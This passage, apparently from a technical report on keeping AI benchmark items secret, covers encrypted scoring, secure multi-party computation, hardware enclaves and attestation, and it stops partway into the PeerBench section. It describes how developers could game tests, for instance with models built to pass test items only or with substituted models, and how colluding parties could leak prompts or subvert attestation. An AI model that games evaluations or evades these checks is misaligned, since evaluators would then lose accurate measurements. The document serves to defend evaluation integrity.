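In Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' version, the next limit is *W*(1 − β) / (1 + *W*(1 − β)), capped at 0.05, where *W* is the current budget. The constant β is the fraction of the budget left after a failed test when the cap does not apply. The table follows their example of three tests, with β = 0.25 and a reward of 0.0125 for each discovery.

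| Test | p-value | Limit | Discovery? | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0361 | Yes | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.2331 | 0.0448 | No | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.0049 | 0.0116 | Yes | 0.0281 |

The paper gives about 0.01 and 0.022 for the last two budgets, but these figures do not follow from its rule. A p-value of 0.02 in the third test would have passed the usual 0.05 standard but failed here, because the second test had used up most of the budget.

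With the usual settings, if none of the effects are real, the expected number of false discoveries is at most 0.05, however many tests researchers run. If some are real, the procedure limits the proportion of discoveries that are false. It doesn't limit the number of true discoveries, since each one replenishes the budget. In simulations on a hundred synthetic datasets, with 64 tests on each, the average rate of false discoveries stayed within 5% even when the data were pure noise.

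The budget can run down quickly. If each failure halves it, after ten failures in a row the next finding needs a p-value below about 1 in 41,000. One researcher could ruin a dataset for everyone by running pointless tests, so the paper suggests that the servers impose quotas.

A published statistic may also help a researcher guess which other tests would succeed. She could then use the budget only on those tests, which the paper acknowledges would cheat the procedure. Publishing only a pass or fail reduces this risk. The simulations covered routine comparisons, so they are weak evidence of how well the procedure works against a researcher who deliberately exploits earlier results.

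An AI evaluator could apply the same procedure to claims that a new version of a model beats the old one. Suppose both versions truly score about 40% on 500 items, and treat their scores as independent. If each failed claim halves the budget, the first claim would require a lead of about 6 percentage points, and a claim after ten failures would require about 13. Rival developers would not want to share one budget, since each developer's failures would shrink it for the others. If five developers each had their own budget of 0.05, the expected total number of false claims could reach 0.25.

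### What the prototype cost to run

The team timed four tests: the t-test, Pearson's correlation, the chi-squared test and the ANOVA F-test. They report that these cover more than 70% of the trials in a sample of 1,828 medical studies. The datasets had between 1,000 and 10,000 rows. The runs used three to five servers, either all in one data centre or spread across several continents.

The owner encrypts a dataset only once, which took less than 32 minutes. The statistical tests took between a few seconds and about nine minutes. That is several orders of magnitude slower than working on unencrypted data, but acceptable to researchers who run a few tests a day. The joint division took a significant part of the time, and most of it in the chi-squared test, which needs one division per category. Each server cost about $110 a month to rent, and the larger machine for the researcher's calculation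 cost about $915.

These timings do not fully measure joint decryption, because the prototype's encryption library, SEAL, did not support splitting the key. The team instead used a single key and simulated the step in which the servers convert encrypted numbers into shares.

### Running a language model on encrypted questions

An AI score is easier to decrypt jointly than a t-test because it needs no secret division. If each correct answer is an encrypted 1 and each wrong answer an encrypted 0, anyone can add them up as in the toy example. The evaluators decrypt only the total, then publicly divide it by the number of items.

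The log would also be more informative than a record of which items the evaluators opened. Once an evaluator has read a batch of 50 items, nobody can tell how many models she tries them on. Under STAR, nobody reads the data, so each result requires a new decryption that the servers can record.

This design is already practical for a multiple-choice test whose questions can be public. The test writers would encrypt a 1 for each correct option and a 0 for every other option. Anyone could then combine the encrypted values for the options a model chose into its encrypted score. A developer could still change one answer, resubmit, and learn from the new score whether the change was right, so the evaluators would have to limit submissions.

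Keeping the questions secret is much harder, because the model must then run on encrypted text. Kanpak and Unat (2026) built a system that does this in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*. The server holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but cannot read the question or the answer. In an AI test, the model owner would run the server and the evaluators would hold the decryption key, so the owner would not see the items and the evaluators would not see the weights.

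They tested it on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters, using one Nvidia H100 processor. Reading the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each further token (a word or part of a word) took 544 seconds. At that rate, 50 items with 100-token answers would take about 34 days. Fifty processors working in parallel could finish in under a day, but GPT-2 small is far weaker than any model evaluators would now want to test. For Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, Kanpak and Unat project that bootstrapping alone would take 0.44 hours per token with a context of only 32 tokens. At that rate, it would take about 44 hours for a 100-token answer, and longer texts take more time per token.

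More specialised designs may be faster. *CipherGenome* (2026) reports that running one component of a genomic model on a single token takes at least 49 to 57 seconds with SEAL on an ordinary processor, but 8.1 microseconds with its own system on an H100 when thousands of tokens are processed at once. The comparison is uneven because the hardware differs and the new system leaves part of the calculation to the client. In an AI test, the evaluators would be the client, and if they had split the key, they would have to repeatedly decrypt intermediate values together.

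The existing components are also not yet compatible. Kanpak and Unat use CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic, which Cini and colleagues name as the exception that their threshold method does not directly support.

Even if encrypted language models ran quickly, a model owner could profit from running a different model in the test from the one it sells. The security argument for these systems assumes that the server follows the protocol, and evaluators cannot check by repeating the run because the model's weights are secret. STAR avoids this problem because the formula for a t-test is public, so its servers can repeat a researcher's calculation.

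## Testing a model by secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation spreads the work of running a model over several machines whose operators need not trust one another. Each machine holds numbers that look random and exchanges messages with the others during the calculation. This is much faster than homomorphic encryption, which lets a model owner answer encrypted questions on its own machine but takes hours per answer even for a small model. However, the questions and the model's weights stay secret only if certain operators do not pool what their machines hold.

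### Multiplying two secret numbers

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. Suppose one weight is 3, which only the model owner knows, and one input is 5, which comes from a test question. Two machines, P and Q, have to compute 3 × 5 without learning either number. All arithmetic is again modulo 17.

The owner splits the 3 into two random-looking shares, 12 and 8, and sends one to each machine. The shares add up to 20, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 17. The evaluators split the 5 into 14 and 8 in the same way.

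The machines can add the two secrets without exchanging messages. P adds its shares and gets 9, Q adds its shares and gets 16, and the total is 25, which is 8 modulo 17. Multiplication is harder because it requires multiplying P's shares by Q's. The usual method, which Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple, which consists of two random numbers and their product. Someone has to prepare the triple beforehand and split it between the machines, as with the secrets.

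| | Value | P's share | Q's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Input | 5 | 14 | 8 |
| First random number | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Second random number | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Product of the random numbers | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Each machine subtracts its share of the first random number from its share of the weight. P gets 10 and Q gets 3. They exchange these results and add them, so both know that the weight is the first random number plus 13. They do the same for the input and learn that it is the second random number plus 1. Neither fact helps them find the weight or the input, because each random number could be anything from 0 to 16.

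The product to be computed is therefore (7 + 13) × (4 + 1), or 7×4 + 13×4 + 1×7 + 13×1. Both machines have the 13 and the 1, so each can work out its share of this sum alone. P computes 6 + 13×9 + 1×2 + 13×1 = 138, which leaves a remainder of 2. Q omits the last term, because P has already counted it, and computes 5 + 13×12 + 1×5 = 166, which leaves 13. These are shares of 15, the correct answer. The machines use them in the next step without revealing them.

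The machines can safely use each triple only once. If they masked a second weight with the same 7, the two published differences would reveal how far apart the weights are.

A model also has to compare numbers and compute functions such as exponentials, which are awkward to build from sums and products. Many recent systems handle these steps with function secret sharing. The machines add a random mask to the secret input and reveal the masked value. Each machine then uses a key prepared in advance for that mask to compute its share of the output.

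To score an item, the machines compare the model's answer with the correct one while both are still in shares. The result, also in shares, is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. As with encrypted scores, the machines reveal only the total. This is simple for multiple-choice questions. If free-form answers needed an AI grader, the machines would have to run it inside the joint calculation too.

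### Snooping and cheating

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may also send false messages. The method above protects only against semi-honest parties. If a model gets 200 items right and P adds 50 to its share of the total, the machines will output 250, and Q will not notice.

SPDZ, the protocol that STAR uses for division, prevents this with a secret multiplier that no machine knows. Suppose it is 4. The machines then hold shares of every value and of its tag, which is the value times 4. The 15 from the example has the tag 60, which leaves 9 when divided by 17. If P changes the 15 to 16, it must also raise the tag by the multiplier, which it has a 1 in 17 chance of guessing. With numbers of realistic size, the chance is negligible.

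Protocols also differ in how many corrupt parties they tolerate. A dishonest-majority protocol keeps the inputs secret as long as one party is honest. An honest-majority protocol fails once half or more of the parties collude, but it usually needs less computation and communication.

Three-of-five sharing fits the second type. As *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) notes, Shamir's shares support linear operations, so the five evaluators can add shared secrets without exchanging messages. If each multiplies its shares of two secrets, the results lie on the product of two quadratics, a degree-four curve that takes five points to determine. So the evaluators can multiply without triples, and securely even if two of them snoop, but all five have to take part. With triples prepared in advance, three would be enough.

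*Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey of secure computation for language models, calls the semi-honest assumption common and finds existing systems less resistant to malicious parties. The assumption suits parties who already trust each other somewhat, but it is less suitable for an AI test because a false score could be worth a great deal to the model owner.

Stronger protection may no longer slow these systems much. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-party system that hides both inputs and weights from malicious parties. Once the preparatory work is done, it reportedly runs about as fast as leading semi-honest systems on BERT and GPT-2, two older language models. *SMASH* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues) proposes another such framework for language models.

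### From diesel engines to decision trees

Before large language models became common, *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proposed testing AI models by secure computation. The paper starts with the example of Volkswagen, which from 2008 sold small diesel cars whose engines ran differently during emissions tests. It also cites reports that Fiat's emission controls switched off after 22 minutes of driving, while the German test lasted 20 minutes. Regulators were free to examine these cars, but they could try only a few driving conditions, and the manufacturers knew which ones.

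The same holds for AI models. The paper proves that for any finite test there could be a model that gets every test question right and everything else wrong. The proof constructs such a model by taking the correct answers and changing all those outside the test. Statistical guarantees about test scores do not rule this out, because they assume that the developer built the model without regard to the test.

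Writing a new test for each model would solve the problem but is expensive. Testing everyone on the same day is cheaper, and the SAT needed only seven forms for 1.8 million students in 2017, but developers would have to wait for the next test date. Buchsbaum and colleagues prefer to compute the score securely so that the buyer can reuse the test, although they acknowledge that the scores themselves leak information. Secure computation also protects the seller, because a buyer who could inspect the model might copy it, or push down the price by designing a test it would fail.

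The experiment used a related problem. A lender has a model that predicts the return on a loan from 48 facts about the customer, and neither the lender nor the customer wants to show the other what they have. The model consisted of 32 decision trees with 16 end points each. Three rented servers ran it under a protocol that withstands malicious behaviour by at most one of them. The calculation took 15.4 seconds, including 13.5 seconds of interaction between the servers, and each server exchanged about 125 megabytes with the others.

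The paper concludes that the method is feasible for many applications because the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the model and the data. That growth makes the method difficult to use on language models. The 32 trees have 480 branching points in total, whereas a model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token.

### TRUCE's five arrangements

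By 2024, Rajore and colleagues could run a language model of 7 billion parameters using secure multi-party computation. Their platform, TRUCE, lets a model owner and a benchmark owner choose among five arrangements, which differ in whom the owners have to trust.

| Arrangement | Who else sees the items | Who else sees the weights | What the parties rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner runs the test through its API | Model owner | Nobody | The model owner's promise not to use the items |
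| Benchmark owner runs an open model | Nobody | Everyone | The benchmark owner's honesty about the score |
| Third party runs the test | Third party | Third party | The third party |
| Enclave runs the test | Nobody | Nobody | The hardware |
| Both owners compute jointly | Nobody | Nobody | Cryptography, and both sides following the protocol |

They timed the last three arrangements on four models: BERT-base, the Hindi language model Airavata, Meta's Llama 2 7B and the image classifier VGG16.

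| Model | Samples | Third party, seconds per sample | Enclave | Joint computation | Total traffic of joint computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,821 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 | 1.3 | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata | 5,010 | 0.0083 | 0.0085 | 12.2 | 75,711 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,153 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 12.3 | 198,997 GB |
| VGG16 | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.3 | 3,167 GB |

For Llama 2 7B, joint computation took about 230 times as long as the other two methods. Testing all 5,153 samples would take about 18 hours, compared with less than five minutes for a trusted third party. A test of 500 similar items would take a tolerable 1.7 hours but generate about 19,000 GB of traffic. The two machines had a link of 24 gigabits per second. Over an ordinary 1-gigabit connection, the 39 GB for a single sample would take several minutes to transfer.

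The language-model timings come from samples of just 100 tokens. Both sides must also know the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret and which an enclave can hide too.

Rajore and colleagues go too far in saying that their joint computation requires no trust in any entity. It runs on Sigma, a system that needs masks and keys that neither party knows in full, and the simplest source of these is a separate dealer. A dealer who colluded with either party could remove the masks from that party's messages and read the other side's secrets. *Cachemir* (2026), which presents a competing system based on homomorphic encryption, counts Sigma among the three-party protocols that need additional trust.

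### Costs in 2025 and 2026

In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) replaced Sigma's hand-built methods for comparisons and curves with a general one, and ran BERT and GPT-style models up to 1.5 times as fast as Sigma. They also ran Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger than the model in TRUCE, on two graphics processors, one for each party.

| Tokens in the text | Calculation time | One-time keys |
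|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.2 seconds | 83 GB |
| 32 | 7.7 seconds | 109 GB |
| 64 | 10.6 seconds | 160 GB |

The times leave out preparing the keys, which took another 4 to 7 seconds. The paper treats weights as public unless it states otherwise, so hiding them could increase the time. BERT-base took 1.1 seconds on 128 tokens in the laboratory, but Ma and colleagues project 9.9 seconds over a long-distance network.

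Other approaches are slower. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Puma* that their three-party system takes just under five minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. Homomorphic encryption avoids the constant exchange of messages, but *MOAI* (2026) takes 2.36 minutes for 128 tokens on BERT, averaged over 256 inputs. That is about 120 times as long as FuseFSS takes in the laboratory, though on different hardware.

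Homomorphic encryption is improving. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that operations other than sums and products took over 70% of the time when Cachemir generated a token. By moving some of these operations to a second encryption scheme, they made generation 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast, which still leaves a large gap.

### Long answers and agents

These timings are mostly for reading a short text once, but a model that writes an answer needs a new pass for every token. It can cache the intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them. *CryptoGen* (2026) shows that secure systems need such a cache too, because otherwise they have to reprocess the whole text for each token.

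The FuseFSS timings for Llama 3.1 8B increase almost exactly linearly with the number of tokens, at 4.7 seconds plus 0.09 seconds per token. The size of the keys follows the same pattern, at 57 GB plus 1.6 GB per token. If this also holds when the model generates one token at a time with a cache, a 1,000-token answer would take about 80 minutes and use 59,000 GB of keys.

Evaluators could reduce the time per item by running 50 items in a batch, so that they share the fixed overhead. All 50 answers might then be ready in 2.6 hours. For a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens per item, the batch would take about 52 hours and use nearly 2.8 million GB of keys. Delivering the keys could take longer than the calculation. The estimate ignores network delays and the extra computation each token needs as the text gets longer. The leading models also have far more than 8 billion parameters.

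Tasks for AI agents are longer still. An agent that reads files and runs programs may process a hundred thousand tokens in one task. *ENSI* (2025) describes inputs of 2,048 tokens, on a model with 700 million parameters, as the largest known scale of secure inference. Cachemir's encrypted cache takes about 17 GB for 1,024 tokens of Llama 3 8B, so a hundred thousand tokens would need around 1,700 GB.

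Agents also use tools, and whenever an agent runs a command or opens a web page, the parties must reveal that request to the machine that carries it out. An evaluator could host the tools itself, but its staff could then see much of the task. Joint computation is therefore practical for short questions to small models but far from practical for the tests that matter most for current systems.

Enclaves add much less overhead than secure multi-party computation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that running Llama 2 in processor enclaves reduced throughput by under 10% and increased latency by under 20%.

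If the weights are public, only the items need protection, and the overhead falls sharply. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) keeps each question on a trusted processor, which masks the numbers before sending the heavy multiplications to an untrusted one. On Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, the trusted processor works for only 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare masks in advance. Evaluators could use this method to rent computing power without showing their items to the provider. A similar system, MOSAIC, also hides the model from the untrusted processors, but it does not check their results and generated tokens at about a tenth of Maverick's speed.

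### Five evaluators and a model owner

For a joint test, the five evaluators would do better to split the text of the items into secret shares than to split the encryption keys, because decrypting the items inside the calculation would add work. At 300 tokens per item and 4 bytes per token, each evaluator's shares of all 500 items would take up only 600 kilobytes.

Any three evaluators can turn their Shamir shares into shares that add up to the secret number. Suppose the number 11 stands for a word in a question, and A, B and C hold the shares 2, 3 and 14 from the earlier example. They multiply these by 3, −3 and 1 and get 6, 8 and 14 modulo 17. These add up to 28, which is 11 modulo 17. Each evaluator does its own multiplication, so nobody has to reveal a share. If other machines are to do the calculation, each evaluator splits its new number again and sends one piece to each machine.

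The choice of machines determines who can break the secrecy. In every arrangement, three evaluators can read the items by pooling their stored shares. The table lists other coalitions that could read the items, and those that could read the weights without the owner's consent.

| Machines that compute the score | Further coalitions that can read the items | Coalitions that can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
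| Model owner and E, with a dealer | Any two of the owner, E and the dealer | E and the dealer |
| A, B and C, if the protocol tolerates one corrupt party | Any two of A, B and C | Any two of A, B and C |
| All five evaluators, if it tolerates two | None | Any three evaluators |
| Model owner, A, B and C, if it tolerates three | None | None |

The first arrangement most resembles TRUCE's and uses the fewest resources, but it undermines the three-of-five rule. Although E's stored shares are useless alone, E and the model owner can read every item they test if they secretly work together. In the second arrangement, which resembles the 2018 experiment, a model owner can read the items by recruiting two evaluators but gains nothing from recruiting only one.

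If all five machines do the computation, the items keep their original threshold, but any three evaluators could steal the owner's model, which may have cost far more to build than the test. The last arrangement avoids this because the owner holds a share of every weight. It requires a dishonest-majority protocol and triples that the four parties prepare together, and any of them can stop the test by withdrawing. The timings above come from systems with two or three parties, so they do not show how long this would take for a language model.

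The protocol must also withstand malicious parties. Otherwise, a single operator could falsify the score and might be able to extract secrets by sending false messages.

Like homomorphic encryption, secure computation does not stop the owner from testing a different model from the one it sells. Publishing a commitment to the weights before the test would stop the owner from changing them between rounds, but somebody would still have to check that the answers customers receive come from those weights. Maverick can check this with little overhead for the server, but only if the weights are public.

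## The 2026 Gemini evaluation inside a hardware enclave

An enclave can run a model at close to its normal speed while keeping both the weights and the test items hidden. The parties put everything on one machine and rely on its hardware to keep the operator out. In TRUCE's timings, this was far faster than computing jointly. In August 2026, Google reported that two outside organisations had tested one of its commercial models this way, using prompts that Google could not see. The reliability of that claim depends on who made the hardware, who ran the cloud, and who checked the software.

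### Who supplied the prompts and who saw them

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the pilot for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The participants call the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "frontier class", but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google had introduced it a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family.

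The non-profit AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) ran one test with prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of how models respond to dangerous or hateful requests. The industry consortium MLCommons runs AILuminate privately. The benchmark's first version had 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps reserve sets so that it can rotate prompts (MLCommons, 2026), and the pilot used a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another test, using its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, software that organisations use to submit code and approve each other's code.

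| Party | What it contributed | What it could read, by design |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Model and the code that runs it | Neither prompts nor responses |
| MLCommons | AILuminate prompts | Its own prompts |
| AVERI | Testing and grading with AILuminate | AILuminate prompts and responses, but not the weights |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts and testing | Its own prompts and responses, but not the weights |

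The design protected each set of prompts from Google but did not split either set among evaluators. AVERI could read every AILuminate prompt it used, and the Singapore institute could read all of its own prompts. The enclave would not have stopped an employee of either organization from passing the prompts to a model owner.

Nobody published a safety score. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. Such a report can also reveal something about the prompts, depending on how much detail it gives about the model's failures. AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind.

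### How an enclave shows what it is running

The manufacturer gives each enclave chip its own secret numbers, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A cloud employee who opened the computer and copied its memory would get only encrypted data.

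Encrypted memory doesn't protect data if the program inside the enclave sends it out. Users therefore need to know what is running before they send anything, and they check this through attestation. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes, and each user compares it with the list they expect.

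A matching hash is only useful if users know which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues want every layer above the chip's firmware to have a reproducible build, so that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. Users then don't have to rebuild the software themselves, because a single honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

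Attestation must also prevent a dishonest operator from replaying an old report, so the user sends a random number that the new report has to include. The operator could also show a genuine report from one machine but collect the data on another. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new pair of keys when it starts and puts the public key in the signed report. The user encrypts the data with that key, and only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt it.

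Users cannot rebuild the chip's firmware because manufacturers keep its source code secret, but they can refuse chips whose firmware is older than a chosen version. Trask and colleagues add that the firmware is identical for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot alter it to target one of them.

### Approving code that nobody may read in full

These checks protect one customer from a cloud company. A model test involves two customers on the same machine, each of whom wants to hide something from the other. Keeping both secrets is easy if the two can agree on all the code. For example, suppose two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. They can both inspect a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and enter their balances.

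In a model test, however, the code itself contains secrets. Model owners don't want to show how they run their models, and evaluators may not want to show how they grade. Trask and colleagues let each side black out the sensitive parts. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data over a network. This lets the evaluator confirm that the hidden code stays within these limits without seeing it.

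The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. The model owner gathers its weights and code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party separately asks the enclave for its signed hashes.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test to develop against.
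5. Each party uploads its real material, blacking out code where necessary.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with the result of the check on the hidden parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they chose when they submitted the code.

In the general design, the enclave releases only aggregate figures to the evaluator and then shuts down. But AVERI also received the prompts and individual responses, because its staff had to decrypt them for grading.

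### When the model owner also runs the cloud

The pilot did not fully follow this design. Running Gemini without any of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the list of permitted functions did not cover all of it. Trask and colleagues say AVERI knew this and accepted it. The code AVERI could not inspect handled the prompts in readable form. It exchanged data through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, but that alone does not prove it had no other way to send data out.

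Google's operating system for the enclave was another weak point. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process, but only Google can reproduce an individual build because doing so requires its private signing keys.

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud operator and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the secrecy. In this evaluation, Intel supplied the processor's protection and Nvidia made the graphics processor, but Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so it would not have needed another cloud company's help to get the prompts. It might not have needed a manufacturer's help either, because its own services also signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator who relied only on Google's verification could not tell if Google vouched for altered software.

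There is no sign that Google did any of this. The technical report states that Google's role in verification "increases the trust placed in it" and leaves the problem to future work. It does not discuss how the collusion argument changes when the cloud operator and the model owner belong to the same company.

Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong. An ordinary API test can leave the prompts in Google's logs, whereas in the pilot Google would have had to subvert its own security product to get them. That makes an accidental leak much less likely, but an evaluator who suspects Google of deliberate cheating has less protection than the announcement implies.

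Enclave hardware has its own weaknesses. Researchers have inferred secrets from side effects of a calculation, such as its timing, and have disturbed chips to make them malfunction. Manufacturers issue fixes, and attestation lets users refuse older versions, but a fix cannot recover test items already leaked. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, which the cloud operator has, so this is another reason to use a cloud that does not belong to the model owner.

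### The 2024 trial and the cost of agreeing

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier version that OpenMined tried in 2024 with Anthropic, an AI company, and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic used a public model, GPT-2, in place of its own, and the institute used five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, in place of its test. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but no secrets would have leaked if the protection had failed.

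The trial divided roles better than the Gemini pilot did. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia graphics processor, so the model owner controlled neither the cloud nor the chips. Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the attestation. According to the trial's account, anyone could run such a service, but users would still have to trust whoever did.

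With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest writing and approving the code. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than computing did.

They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not from the pilot. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, give 5–7% for ordinary use. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave services, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. For GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, they report 6.7% on eight Nvidia H200 processors.

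The overhead rose to 33% when Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that ran the model on Tinfoil's platform, attached a tool that records what happens inside the model. An enclave must encrypt everything that passes between the main processor and the graphics processors. Producing a token normally takes one instruction, but with the tool it takes hundreds, and each must be encrypted. Evaluators who only need a model's answers would avoid most of this overhead.

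The GLM-5.1 figures also show that enclaves can hold much larger models than the one in the Gemini pilot, which ran on a single graphics processor. Trask and colleagues want to move to clusters of machines, but according to the 2024 account, timing patterns in the messages between a cluster's processors could reveal secrets about the model.

### Linking a score to the model customers use

None of the seven steps checks that the weights in the enclave are the ones Google offers to customers. Secure multi-party computation doesn't check this either, but enclaves can be used to do so. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the enclave computes hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, then publishes a signed record that links these hashes to the score. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads it, checks that its hash matches the record,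 and returns signed evidence with each answer.

The model owner would have to serve its customers from enclaves too. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was far too slow for that, because it used Amazon enclaves without graphics processors. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Each token cost about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but its table shows that this is the gap between an ordinary processor without an enclave and the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics-processor enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five. The GLM-5.1 figures now suggest that estimate was pessimistic.

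### A derived design: sending key shares to an enclave

The pilot kept the prompts from the model owner but let the evaluator read them. Three-of-five sharing prevents any two evaluators from opening the stored items, but someone still reads them during a test. Combining the two methods would solve both problems. The design below is derived from published components, and no AI evaluation is known to have used it.

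As before, the dealer has encrypted each of the 500 items with its own key and split each key among the five evaluators. Before a round, the evaluators agree on a program for the enclave. It must load the model, decrypt the 50 items in the public draw, run the model without network access, score the answers, and release only the total. Each evaluator rebuilds the program from source and notes its hash. When the enclave starts, each evaluator checks the attestation report. If the report is genuine and its hash matches the one the evaluator noted, the evaluator encrypts its shares of the 50 keys with the enclave's public key and sends them. The enclave can decrypt the items once it has shares from three evaluators.

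The toy numbers show how A sends its share to the enclave. Suppose the enclave's private key is 6, so its public key is 8⁶ = 9 modulo 103. A holds the share 2 of an item's key. A draws a random number, say 3, and computes 8³ = 100 and 9³ = 8, both modulo 103. It adds the 8 to its share and sends the enclave 100 and 10. The enclave raises 100 to the power of 6 modulo 103, which also gives 8, and subtracts this from 10 to recover the 2. It gets 3 and 14 from B and C in the same way, then computes the item's key as 3×2 − 3×3 + 14 = 11. Schnabl and colleagues use a similar method, with encryption of realistic strength, to send whole models and test sets to an enclave.

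The table shows how many of the 500 items different parties could read in a round of 50 if they broke the rules.

| Who tries to read the items | One evaluator holds the set and uses an enclave | Three evaluators open a batch, one reads it and tests through an API | Three evaluators send shares to an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator running the round | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| The model owner, without help | 0 | 50 | 0 |
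| Any three evaluators | 500, if one of them holds the set | 500 | 500 |
| Someone who breaks into the enclave | 50 | No enclave to break | 50 |

The last figure in the table is 50 and not 500 because each item has its own key.

The design also makes repeated tests visible. The enclave creates new keys each time it starts, so nobody can restart it and reuse old messages to test a second model. Every run needs new shares from three evaluators, who can count the runs. The approved program must also limit each run to one model.

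All five evaluators approve the program, but any three could still send their shares to a different program. The design also doesn't address what the dealer and the item authors already know.

The evaluators should verify the attestation independently, just as they hold their shares independently. If all five rely on one service to verify it, whoever controls that service can trick them into sending their shares to a program that copies the items. The threshold of three would then give no protection, since one dishonest party could get everything the evaluators release. At least three evaluators should check the manufacturer's signature with their own software, so that a false report could deceive at most two of them, too few to open an item. They should also choose a cloud with no ties to the model owner.

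Schnabl and colleagues point out that repeating a test on enclaves from different manufacturers makes the score harder to falsify but the data easier to steal, because an attacker can get the data by breaking any one of the enclaves. The evaluators could instead use secure multi-party computation, with each machine inside an enclave from a different manufacturer. An attacker would then have to break several enclaves, but the test would be as slow as other computations of this kind.

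Grading is a more practical obstacle. AVERI's staff read the model's responses to judge whether they were harmful, and nobody could do this in the derived design. For open-ended responses, the evaluators would have to run an AI grader inside the enclave, as in a joint computation, and trust its judgement. They would also miss any errors in the answer key. If they retire the 50 items after the round, they can then open them, remove faulty ones, and correct the score. Correcting the score would require the enclave to store the model's answers encrypted, with the decryption key split among the five evaluators in the same way.

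## PeerBench and NoCherry: many holders, each with its own hidden tests

Instead of sharing a test set, each of the five evaluators could write 100 items, keep them secret and run them on every model. The published score would combine the five results. No dealer or editor would see all 500 items. Two colluders would know only the 200 items they wrote, as if a dealer had given each evaluator a separate 100. But each evaluator could leak or manipulate its own items without help, which three-of-five sharing prevents.

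Medical researchers have tried roughly this approach in the Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge, where algorithms compete to outline brain tumours on test scans held at sites around the world. According to Vanderbilt University's *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025), the best algorithms generally performed well on scans from 32 institutions, though differences in the data sometimes hurt their performance. An AI benchmark with money at stake also needs rules for test holders who might cheat.

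### The life of a PeerBench test

Wohnig and colleagues propose such rules in PeerBench, a benchmarking platform with a prototype online. Contributors write tests, reviewers rate them, and model creators let the platform query their models. A coordination server connects the three groups. Contributors and reviewers register with credentials such as an institutional email address and put down a deposit, which they lose if they misbehave.

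Each test goes through five steps:

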